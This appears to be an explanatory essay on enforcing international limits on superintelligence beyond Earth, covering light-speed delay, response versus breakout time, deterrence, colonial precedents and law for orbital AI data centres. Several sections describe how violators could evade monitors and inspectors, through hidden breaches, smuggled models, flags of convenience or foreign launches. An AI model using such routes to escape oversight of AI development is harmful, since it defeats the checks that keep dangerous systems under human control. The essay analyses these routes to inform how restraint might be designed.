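# Enforcing AI restraint across space: light-speed delay, distant colonies and when to expand

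## What AI restraint is and what enforcing it requires

Researchers and campaigners who fear what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do have proposed that the world's governments agree to hold some of it back. Their enforcement plans assume conditions on Earth, where inspectors can fly to almost any data centre within about a day and messages arrive in a fraction of a second. Inspectors and messages would take much longer to reach a settlement far out in space.

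Suppose the agreement exists and works. A ship then leaves for Proxima Centauri, the star nearest to the Sun, at a tenth of the speed of light and arrives after about 42 years. The settlers keep to the agreement, but their great-grandchildren, who never had a say in it, build a computer industry and later a machine of the kind that Earth has banned. Earth cannot learn of this for at least 4.25 years, and a second ship sent on the day the news arrived would take another 42 years to get there. Astronomers have measured the distance, and the delays are calculated from it. The ship, the colony and the great-grandchildren's behaviour are conjecture, and no spacecraft has yet reached a hundredth of the ship's speed.

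### The limits, and why some people want them

AI restraint means agreed limits on building or running AI systems that people judge dangerous. The limit can be a pause, a permanent ban or a cap, for example on the computing power used to train a single system. Most current proposals aim at superintelligence (ASI in some sources), which is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work.

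MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training, along with dangerous research, until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk. People would keep today's safe applications. In *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, another nonprofit, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it, and according to Axios' *First look* (2026) it believes that people can delay superintelligence but cannot prevent it forever. Neither plan is a permanent ban. Even *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose preamble warns of human extinction, would have the parties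 prevent superintelligence "under present conditions". No state has adopted any of these texts.

The case for restraint starts from the claim in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its agreement that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's governance team, lists four dangers: people could lose control of AI systems whose goals differ from theirs, malicious or careless people could use AI to make weapons of mass destruction, great powers could go to war over AI, and a harmful order such as a stable global dictatorship could become permanent. These are judgements about machines that nobody has built, and many AI researchers reject them. The agenda concedes that a halt would be hard to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy.

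The word "anywhere" in MIRI's claim makes the agreement hard to enforce. If the claim is right, restraint protects people only as well as it holds in the place where it is weakest. It is far from obvious whether "anywhere" includes a planet four light-years away, and the answer matters a good deal.

### Seeing, deciding, acting, deterring

An enforcement regime consists of the people, machines and rules that detect a breach of AI restraint, decide how to respond and stop it. If it does this reliably, it also deters breaches.

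To detect a breach, the regime needs sensors or inspectors close to the activity and a way to tell forbidden work from permitted work. On Earth, the best way to enforce restraint for now is to control hardware, because training a frontier system takes many thousands of advanced chips. MIRI argues that a coalition in control of the chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing can detect and deter violations even if some countries never join. Telling forbidden work from permitted work is harder, because harmless and dangerous computing can look alike from outside, as Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* The coalition would lose its control over hardware in a self-sufficient colony, which has to make its own chips.

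A decision about a breach requires an authority that the parties accept, a standard of proof, and a procedure that runs faster than the breach. These requirements conflict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* discusses surveillance systems that operate only when several independent parties give permission. This protects people against abuse, but each additional permission takes time.

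Acting against a violation requires force or pressure that arrives in time. Scher's measures against treaty violators include sanctions and destroying infrastructure. Sanctions would do little to a distant, self-sufficient colony, which would hardly trade, and destroying a data centre requires a missile or a saboteur within range.

Deterrence takes the least effort of the four, since nobody has to carry out a threat that works. But the violator has to fear the punishment, and the punisher has to be willing to act and still exist when the time comes. A government that expects its superintelligence to put it beyond anyone's reach has little reason to fear punishment. Over long distances, the punisher's willingness looks doubtful too. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, discusses an aggressor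 who conquers a neighbouring galaxy. Civilisations in other galaxies might need millions of years to hear of it and prepare a response, and each would prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishing to others.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom explains why someone might want enforcement this strict. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

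Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce, and only nine states had nuclear weapons when he wrote. He argues that this was luck, because nobody knew in advance that physics would make bombs so hard to build. Advanced chips now play a role in AI restraint similar to that of fissile material in arms control, and a method that made them unnecessary would undermine restraint much as bombs made from glass, metal and a battery would undermine arms control.

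The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

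1. Limited preventive policing. No state can watch and intercept its people so reliably that an individual or small group finds it virtually impossible to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose the act.
2. Limited global governance. The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power or convenience, and a few (Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

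The paper discusses superintelligence mainly in a note, as a real-world example of the vulnerability that arises when powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. A leading developer may have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival who will take greater risks. If building such a system later became cheap, the danger would be more like that of the glass-and-battery bomb, which a few people with bad intentions could use to cause devastation.

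Bostrom considers four ways to protect civilization from dangerous technologies. He dismisses a general halt to technological development, because inventive activity would have to cease almost everywhere and the stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He thinks changing people's motives would help little. Halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one remaining person could be enough. The other two remedies are extremely effective preventive policing within states and strong global governance between them, and some vulnerabilities require both.

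He does allow for narrow bans, and gives laser enrichment of uranium as an example of research to discourage. AI restraint is a ban of this sort, but states also need governance to agree on the limit and keep to it when defection is tempting, and policing to hold their own laboratories and citizens to it.

Bostrom illustrates how intrusive enforcement might be with a tag that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones whose feed an AI checks in real time. He calculates that it would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world economic output. He acknowledges that such a system could entrench a despot, and he does not say whether the world should build it. He considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

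Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such a world would have no coordination problem. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify, as could a moral code that everyone shares, if its followers can monitor and enforce compliance well enough. A singleton may allow great variety beneath it. Its obvious weakness is that if it goes bad, there is no other state to invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model.

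Bostrom adds that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach. The same reasoning applies to his two remedies, because an independent colony is outside Earth's policing and governance. Each new colony therefore restores the semi-anarchic condition that the agreement on Earth had worked to end. This is why *Space governance*, a profile from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, warns that rushing to settle space with relatively little governance could make it far harder for all of humanity to agree to ban a powerful weapons technology.

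### Why the task does not end

The proposed pauses are meant to end, but enforcement may have to continue afterwards. Under the hypothesis, a vulnerability closes only when people find an affordable protection or lose the ability to make the dangerous thing. If no protection is possible and technology does not regress, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Lifting a pause on superintelligence would then let people build systems that had passed whatever test the agreement set, but somebody would still have to stop the ones that had not.

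The other reason is timing. Bostrom expects that surveillance and international institutions take years or decades to build, while the warning before a catastrophe could be as short as hours or days. The means of enforcement therefore have to exist beforehand and keep working even when no threat is visible.

Settlement adds a statistical argument. Jordan Stone, in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that a new superintelligence would remain a threat even after people had solved the problem of aligning AI with human aims somewhere else, and that the chance of disaster grows with the number of independent civilisations able to cause one. If each colony has a probability p of causing it in any one century, then N colonies over t centuries have a probability of

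P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

that at least one does. Take p as one in a million, purely for illustration. A single planet runs a risk of 0.001 per cent over a thousand years. A hundred thousand colonies over the same period run a risk of 63 per cent, and over five thousand years 99.3 per cent. The calculation is sound, but its inputs are guesses. It treats the colonies as independent and p as constant, and if institutions improved fast enough to push p towards zero the total could stay small indefinitely. An enforcement regime is, in effect, an attempt to do that.

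### Distance as delay

Light delay is the time a signal takes to cross a distance at the speed of light, 299,792 kilometres per second. The delays below are calculated from measured distances, which vary in precision (the galaxy, for example, has no sharp edge).

| Place | Distance from Earth | One-way light delay |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,000 km on average | about 1.3 seconds |
| Mars | 55 to 400 million km | about 3 to 22 minutes |
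| Neptune | about 4.5 billion km | about 4 hours |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.25 light-years | 4.25 years |
| Far side of the Milky Way | roughly 75,000 light-years | roughly 75,000 years |
| Andromeda galaxy | about 2.5 million light-years | about 2.5 million years |

A question and its answer take twice as long as a one-way signal, so an inspector on Earth who queries a computer at Proxima Centauri waits eight and a half years for the reply. No known physics allows a faster signal. Under special relativity, which a century of experiments has supported, a message that travelled faster than light would, for some observers, arrive before it was sent. Entangled particles are correlated across any distance, but nobody can use them to send a message. General relativity has solutions that contain shortcuts through space, such as wormholes, but nobody has observed one or knows how to make one. Better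 engineering can shorten the decision and the journey, but it cannot change the figures in the right-hand column.

The designer of an enforcement regime must therefore first ask how long an outside force needs to stop a breach, and how long the violator needs before nobody can stop it. The answers will differ between data centres in Earth orbit or on the Moon, where a signal takes about a second or less, and settlements on Mars or beyond, where signals take minutes to hours and flights take months or years. Among the stars, the designer faces political and military questions, including whether independent colonies would become rivals and, if so, whether distance would favour the attacker or the defender. A colony that can defend itself easily might be safe from a neighbour's forbidden AI, unless that AI could do a kind of harm that no defence stops. If such harms exist, somebody has to prevent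 the breach on the spot, which is why Forethought proposes sending an AI enforcer with every colony. The designer must then ask whether distant copies of an enforcer could keep to the same rules for thousands of years, how much people would have to settle before they let the first ship leave for another star, and what would stop someone from leaving sooner.

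## Comparing response time with breakout time

Response time is how long an outside force needs to stop a breach of AI restraint, and breakout time is how long the violator needs to reach the point where nobody can stop it, both counted from the start of the breach. Enforcement from outside works only when response time is shorter than breakout time. For a colony at distance d from the enforcers,

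response time = d/c + decision time + d/v

where c is the speed of light and v is the speed of the ship that carries the force.

Arms controllers already reason this way about nuclear weapons. The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted to lengthen the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Supporters of the deal thought a year was enough because inspectors were already in the country and aircraft could reach it in hours.

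The first term, d/c, is the light delay on the news of the breach. Decision time runs from the arrival of the news to the ship's departure, and includes checking the report, debating it and building ships if none are ready. The last term is the flight time, which assumes that the ship travels at full speed all the way, although a real ship has to speed up and, if it is going to inspect or occupy anything, slow down again.

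The formula also assumes that the enforcers can detect the breach from where they are, which they almost certainly cannot do from another star. If the colony ran a data centre drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, all of that power would end up as heat. A telescope could in principle detect this heat, but Proxima Centauri itself gives off roughly 600 trillion times as much. Even a telescope that could separate the two would show only that there was a source of heat.

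News of a breach has to come from a sensor or an inspector inside the colony, and the violators have reason to tamper with both. If they hide the breach for ten years, the response time grows by ten years. The regime could make its monitors send an hourly coded message that nobody else can forge, so that silence raises the alarm. Earth would still notice the silence 4.25 years late, and Proxima's violent flares could also knock out a transmitter. The authority on Earth would then have to decide whether to send a fleet without knowing if the silence meant a breach or a broken transmitter.

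### The calculation for Proxima Centauri

The table leaves out any time for deciding, and it assumes that Earth learns of the breach as soon as light allows.

| Ship speed | News reaches Earth | Flight | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 4.25 years | 42.5 years | about 47 years |
| 0.5c | 4.25 years | 8.5 years | about 13 years |
| 0.99c | 4.25 years | 4.3 years | about 8.5 years |

All three ships are hypothetical. Voyager 1, travelling at about 17 kilometres per second, would need some 75,000 years to cover the distance. Even the last row is optimistic. A ship that accelerated at one g (the pull of gravity at the Earth's surface) for half the journey and braked for the other half would take about 5.9 years and never exceed 0.95c, so the response time would be about ten years. An uncrewed ship might accelerate harder, but no ship can bring the response time below 8.5 years, twice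 the light delay.

Slow political decisions matter more as ships get faster. Five years of deliberation adds about a tenth to the response time if ships travel at 0.1c, and more than half if they travel at 0.99c.

A designer can also use the formula to find how far away enforcement still works for a given breakout time. If breakout takes one year, a fleet travelling at 0.1c can police anything within 0.09 light-years, which includes all the Sun's planets but no other star. At 0.99c the limit is half a light-year, still short of any other star. If breakout takes ten years, the faster fleet can reach the three stars of the Alpha Centauri system, including Proxima, but no others. Even if breakout takes a century, the slower fleet can cover only about ten of the galaxy's 100 billion or more stars.

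The regime could respond sooner by sending ships before anything has gone wrong. If Earth launched one every year at 0.1c, about forty would be on the way to Proxima at any moment, and the next would never be more than a year from arrival. This would be expensive, and it would leave the decision to act with the crew, because waiting for Earth's approval after arriving would take eight and a half years. Such a patrol would be close to an enforcer that lives in the colony.

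### How long a breakout might take

Nobody has measured a breakout time, since nobody has built a superintelligence. The nearest evidence is how fast present systems improve, and much of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* charts how long a task can be, measured by the time a human expert needs, before a model's expected success rate falls to half. The figure was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to the chart in May 2026. A radio message sent towards Proxima on the day GPT-4 came out will not arrive until the middle of 2027.

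The rise is at least 270-fold, but this figure should be read with caution. A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a newcomer without background knowledge, not how long a model works alone. The tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite described by METR (2026) were eight hours or longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Models therefore improved from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

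Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Their November 2026 update included longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR's staff asked the models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful.

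Records from inside the companies suggest that AI agents are less capable than METR's chart implies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks worth two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23 per cent in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview four hours at that success rate. Naam concedes that a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings if growth is exponential, but he argues that real-world growth has been much slower than forecast.

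Other evidence points to acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of help from AI. The plausible range was 1.5 to 2.8. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speedup. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted the most important data. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and notes that most of her colleagues expect the worst risks to be a few years off.

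This evidence can't support a forecast for a colony that does not exist, and extrapolating the trend for decades would be worthless, but it does show how slow a 47-year response is. A fleet travelling at 0.1c would arrive in time only if breakout took about half a century. A sceptic can doubt every forecast of superintelligence by 2028 without believing breakout would take that long. The sceptic has a better case for thinking the fastest conceivable ships would arrive in time, since a breakout time of ten or fifteen years is not absurd.

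Breakout might take more or less time in a colony than at a company on Earth. The colony would have to build its own chip factories, which could take decades. But its settlers would know everything that people on Earth knew when the ship left, and a finished model fits on ordinary storage drives. If somebody smuggled one aboard, the violators would need only enough chips to run it, and breakout might take weeks.

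The designer of an agreement has some control over breakout time, because the agreement defines what counts as a breach. If it bans only superintelligence, the breach comes late and breakout time is short. If it also bans large chip factories, as a possible sign of superintelligence to come, the breach comes years earlier, and a factory is harder to hide than a program. But a colony must then do without a great deal of harmless computing.

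### Punishment that arrives late

If nobody can stop a breach in time, perhaps the threat of punishment can prevent it. Suppose a violator weighs the gain from the breach, G, against the loss it would suffer from punishment, L. The punishment comes after T years with probability p, and the violator discounts the future at a rate r per year. The threat deters it if

p × L / (1 + r)^T > G

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, which is ordinary for economic decisions, a loss 47 years away counts for a quarter of its size. With a response time of 47 years, even a certain punishment must therefore impose a loss more than four times the violator's gain to deter a violation. If the violator thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the fleet will come, the loss must be more than forty times the gain.

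But a government that plans for centuries, or a machine that expects to last for them, might discount the future at only a tenth of a per cent a year, and a punishment 47 years away would then keep 95 per cent of its weight. The greater difficulty is p, the chance that the punishment succeeds. The fleet that meets the colony's superintelligence will have left Earth decades earlier, built by people who kept to the limits that the colony broke, so the punisher might have to break those limits too if it wanted better odds.

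Earth may also be unwilling to punish a violation. By the time the news arrives, the colony has already built the machine, and a punitive expedition would be very expensive and wouldn't undo that. The benefit would be to warn other colonies, but the warning would reach them slowly. A colony ten light-years from Proxima would see the punishment 57 years after the offence. Earth could commit itself in advance with a fleet that launches automatically. Soviet engineers built a comparable system, Perimeter, to pass on nuclear launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. But an automatic fleet makes every false alarm dangerous, and a false alarm is hard to check from four light-years away.

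Withdrawing a benefit takes fewer resources than sending ships, and it takes effect at the speed of light. Forethought tests this with an imagined bargain between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy, each of whom spends resources on something the other values. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps up his side for more than two million years before he hears of it, and Andy's other partners may take even longer to find out.

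The same bargain can work between nearby stars. Suppose each side gains 1 unit a year from honest trade, 1.5 while it cheats undetected and nothing once the other side stops trading. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater can keep it up for more than about 37 years. News of the cheating and the response to it each take one light delay to arrive, so the threat to stop trading is enough to deter partners up to about 18 light-years apart. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that distance alone does not rule out deterrence among the closest stars. For AI restraint, however, the threat would be weaker, because a self-sufficient colony would want little from Earth except knowledge, and one with a superintelligence would soon not need even that.

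Late punishment also falls on the wrong people. After 47 years many of those who ordered the breach would be dead. At a hundred light-years, a fleet travelling at 0.1c would arrive 1,100 years late. The people it found would be some forty generations removed from the offence and, on any ordinary view of guilt, innocent. States have accepted nuclear deterrence even though it also threatens millions of innocent people, but that threat is aimed at leaders who would themselves suffer the consequences within the hour. A threat to a violator's distant descendants works only if the violator cares about them. No threat prevents an accidental breach, in which colonists build something they sincerely believe is within the rules.

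### Authority without reach

In *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, Jacob Haqq-Misra (2023) examines what authority a state could keep over people at another star. He proposes testing any scheme of government against existing space law, the historical record of treaties and what he calls hard constraints. He does not discuss AI or give travel times.

The first hard constraint is survival. People in space must manufacture the air they breathe, and life support limits how many can live in a ship or settlement, so births have to balance deaths. A settlement on Mars could receive deliveries from Earth about every 26 months, but an interstellar mission must supply itself, and its managers must train their own successors over generations. Messages also take longer to arrive as the ship travels farther away. Haqq-Misra concludes that this "may inevitably require some degree of autonomy for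 decision-making". He also counts political feasibility as a hard constraint, meaning that a scheme needs a believable path from present conditions. That is a political judgement and deserves less confidence than the limits on air and signals.

States keep some legal authority in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids them to claim territory there, but each state keeps jurisdiction over the objects it registers and the people aboard them, and must authorise and continually supervise what its companies do there. States may also inspect one another's installations on celestial bodies after reasonable advance notice. Haqq-Misra doubts that anyone could send an inspector to another star, and expects few demands for it. Without inspections, states would be left with jurisdiction over a ship and its crew, but no claim to the ground they land on. It is unclear whether this jurisdiction would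 cover a computer that the crew's grandchildren build from local rock, or the grandchildren themselves.

Judging from history, he expects the major spacefaring states to resist any new international body with power over space activities, and he expects too few of them to join new space treaties for those treaties to matter. His examples include the Moon Agreement of 1979, which no state with launch capability has joined, and the Law of the Sea Convention, which the United States stayed out of partly because it created an authority over the seabed. He calls these expectations a working hypothesis that may prove wrong. If he is right, a state's most useful remaining power comes before departure, when it can refuse to authorise a launch or attach conditions to it.

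### Empires that governed by letter

States have ruled across long delays before. *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, an opinion essay in The Space Review, draws on the Hanseatic League of medieval trading cities and on chartered companies that governed territory overseas, such as the Dutch and British East India Companies. It argues that jurisdiction weakens with distance once the facts can change before instructions arrive. Edmund Burke made a similar point to the British Parliament in 1775, weeks before the American war began: "Seas roll, and months pass, between the order and the execution".

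Rulers coped with slow communication by trusting local officials and judging them later. A letter from Madrid took months to reach Mexico and could take more than a year to reach Manila. Spanish officials who thought a royal order unsuitable could declare that they obeyed but did not comply, suspend it and write home for new instructions. When their term ended, they faced a public inquiry into their conduct. They had reason to fear it because they usually depended on the crown for their next post. A common religion and law, trade with Spain and the need for protection against rival empires also did much to keep the colonies loyal.

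Late punishment had mixed results even then. Richard Wellesley, governor-general in Calcutta from 1798, conquered large parts of India while the East India Company's directors in London complained about the cost. He left in 1805 after losing their support, but the company kept most of the territory. The Hanseatic League did better by shutting members out of its trade. It expelled Cologne in 1471 for siding with England, and the city, which depended on trade, rejoined within a few years.

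The analogy with colonial empires fails mainly because their rulers could tolerate some disobedience. The Spanish crown could accept widespread smuggling in Spanish America as long as enough silver reached Seville, but AI restraint may not survive a single successful breach. An imperial governor could also expect to go home and answer for his conduct, whereas an official at Proxima would probably die there. And the empires eventually got the telegraph, which from 1870 carried messages between London and India in hours or less, while no invention will shorten the light delay.

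Enforcers on Earth would have one advantage over empires before the telegraph, whose news and soldiers crossed the ocean at the same speed. A radio message to Proxima would travel ten times as fast as a fleet at 0.1c, so new instructions could reach a loyal agent in the colony decades before reinforcements could. The comparison with empires fits Mars better than the stars, because a flight to Mars takes months, as the voyage to India did, and the first settlers will depend on supplies from Earth.

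## Supervising AI computing in Earth orbit and on the Moon

Two of the three terms in the response-time formula are very small close to Earth. A signal takes about seven thousandths of a second to reach a satellite 2,000 kilometres overhead, and a missile that is ready to fire can hit a target in low orbit within about ten minutes. The remaining difficulties are noticing the breach at all and the time needed to decide on a response, which depends on law and politics. Several companies intend to put large amounts of AI computing into orbit, so enforcers will probably face these problems well before anyone settles another planet.

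### What is in orbit and what companies plan

Very little AI computing was in orbit in late 2026. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched one Nvidia H100, a chip used to train and run AI models. According to The Next Web, the company ran Google's language model Gemma on it and was the first to train a language model in space. The Chinese company ADA Space had launched the first twelve of a planned 2,800 satellites in May 2025. Those twelve together perform about five quadrillion operations per second, roughly the work of two or three H100s, while a standard server on the ground holds eight H100s.

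SpaceX has by far the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, for permission to operate up to a million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the system, called Starmind, on 25 November. Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had opposed it. The concerns were partly about collisions and failed satellite disposals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

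SpaceX will lose the authorisation unless it has one satellite in service by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026). It must also file a final debris plan before it deploys anything above 600 kilometres. Every orbit in the sample layout in SpaceX's March filing to the FCC, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), is higher than that.

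The figure of one million satellites is a legal ceiling and a poor forecast. Libnanews' *SpaceX* (2026) calculates that SpaceX would have to launch nearly 137 satellites a day to get from one to 100,000 in two years. All the world's operators launched just over 4,000 payloads in 2025. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for investors, gives 2028 as the earliest date for the first AI satellites, and the company has warned investors that the business may never be profitable.

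Other companies have smaller plans. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists Google's Project Suncatcher, which could begin launches in 2027, and Blue Origin's application for 51,600 satellites. Starcloud scheduled a 200-kilowatt satellite for October 2026. It has told the FCC that large cloud companies have sent it letters of interest worth $13.1 billion, although such letters are seldom binding.

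New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* lists a peak power of 250 kilowatts for each Starmind satellite. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts, so one satellite could power two racks, or 144 chips. A one-gigawatt data centre on the ground holds about 8,000 such racks, or about 576,000 chips, and SpaceX already describes its Memphis cluster as gigawatt-scale. Matching it would take at least 4,000 Starmind satellites at full power, and the 100,000 due by 2035 would have a combined peak power of 25 gigawatts. The satellite figures are calculated from design values for a satellite that has not flown.

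### Why training in orbit is harder than running a model

The main obstacle to training a frontier model in orbit is the network. Training spreads the work over hundreds of thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, compares a gigawatt on the ground with a gigawatt in orbit by their bisection bandwidth, the traffic that a network can carry between one half of its machines and the other. For N racks on the ground, each with W links of bandwidth B, it is

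½ × N × W × B

and for N satellites in a three-dimensional grid, each linked by laser to its six neighbours, it is

N^(2/3) × B

With 8,000 racks or satellites, the ground network can carry 4,000 × W × B and the satellites 400 × B. If the links are equally fast, the ground network can carry at least ten times as much, and its advantage grows with every link added to a rack. Van Berkel concludes that running finished models in orbit may be feasible, but that training frontier models there is unlikely to compete with training on the ground.

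He calls his model crude, and "compete" refers to cost and speed. Somebody trying to avoid inspectors might accept a slow and expensive training run. Launch costs would not stop them either if SpaceX's Starship rocket becomes as cheap as people expect. Van Berkel estimates that launching a gigawatt would then cost about 2 billion dollars, compared with 35 to 60 billion to build a similar data centre on the ground. An agreement that limits running dangerous systems as well as building them would have to deal with satellites even if nobody ever trained a model on one.

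### Which state may do what

The Outer Space Treaty applies to all of this, but it is a list of principles. *AI in Outer Space* (Bharadwaj and Azcárate Ortega, 2026) compares it to a constitution, which leaves the details to other laws. None of the treaty's articles mentions computing. An AI agreement would have to work with Articles VI, VIII and XII, which settle who supervises a spacecraft, who has jurisdiction over it and who may visit it.

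Article VI requires a state to supervise its companies in space and makes it responsible for what they do there. Other governments could therefore hold the United States responsible for Starmind's conduct, but only if Starmind broke an international rule. If the state that licenses an orbital data centre has not joined an AI agreement, its companies can train any model there without violating space law.

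In practice, supervision covers much less than the treaty's phrase "continuing supervision" suggests. The FCC reformed its satellite licensing in July 2026 to concentrate on radio spectrum, harmful interference, national security and debris, according to Akin Gump's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026). Libnanews notes that the Starmind decision concerns the backup radio frequencies SpaceX would use if its laser links failed. The FCC's remit does not require it to ask which models a satellite runs. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches, does check whether a commercial payload would jeopardise the country's international obligations, except for matters that other agencies regulate. If the United States joined an AI agreement, officials could use this check to ask about a satellite's chips.

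Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, registering a space object gives a state jurisdiction over it, much as a ship falls under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. A Chinese official has no more right to switch off an American satellite than to give orders on an American ship on the high seas. The Registration Convention of 1975 requires the registering state to tell the United Nations when and where it launched the object, its basic orbit and its general function. The state can describe the function in a short phrase and need not mention chips or power.

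Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty comes closest to a right of inspection, but it covers only installations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, not satellites. Article IV forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit but provides no way to check. American officials say that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, and they have linked the project to Cosmos 2553, a Russian satellite launched in 2022. Russia denies it. Anyone with a good radar can follow the satellite's orbit, but that hasn't settled the dispute.

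### Flags of convenience

A satellite operator could try to avoid an AI agreement by setting up a subsidiary in a country outside it and getting its licence there, much as shipowners register vessels in Panama or Liberia for lighter rules and taxes. The Outer Space Treaty leaves room for this because it does not define the "appropriate" state that must supervise a company. In 2021 Rwanda filed plans for about 327,000 satellites with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. The company behind the plans, E-Space, was a project of the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. Nothing suggests that he was dodging safety rules, but the filing shows how easily a small state can become the formal home of a huge constellation.

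An operator can evade its regulator by launching on a foreign rocket, as Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, did in 2018. The FCC had refused to license Swarm's four tiny satellites because it feared that radars could not track them reliably, but Swarm launched them anyway on an Indian rocket. The FCC found out after the launch, and Swarm paid a penalty of 900,000 dollars. The FCC could impose the penalty because Swarm had its people and its future business in the United States, and a company with neither would have had little to fear.

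Evading an AI agreement this way would still be harder than reflagging a ship, because the operator needs a rocket and advanced chips. The United States and China launch the great majority of the world's payload mass, and a handful of factories make the chips. Under Article VII of the treaty, a state remains liable for damage caused by objects launched from its territory, whatever country issued the licence. If both countries joined an agreement and applied it to everything they launch, a flag of convenience would be useful only to an operator who had found a rocket and chips elsewhere.

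### What the draft AI agreements cover

MIRI's draft agreement has articles on training, chips, chip factories, research and inspections, but none on space. Its limits apply to hardware, however, so they would also cover clusters in space. Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. With their supporting equipment, 16 H100s draw about 20 kilowatts, half the power that van Berkel estimates the solar panels on one of SpaceX's current Starlink internet satellites deliver. A Starmind satellite with 144 Blackwell chips would exceed the limit many times over.

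MIRI's draft relies on inspectors entering buildings, and a satellite can't be inspected that way. Read strictly, the draft would count every Starmind satellite as an unmonitored cluster from launch, which would amount to a ban on orbital data centres, intended or not. Read loosely, it would exempt the whole constellation. The parties would have to choose between these readings, and that would be much easier before 100,000 satellites were in orbit and a powerful company depended on them.

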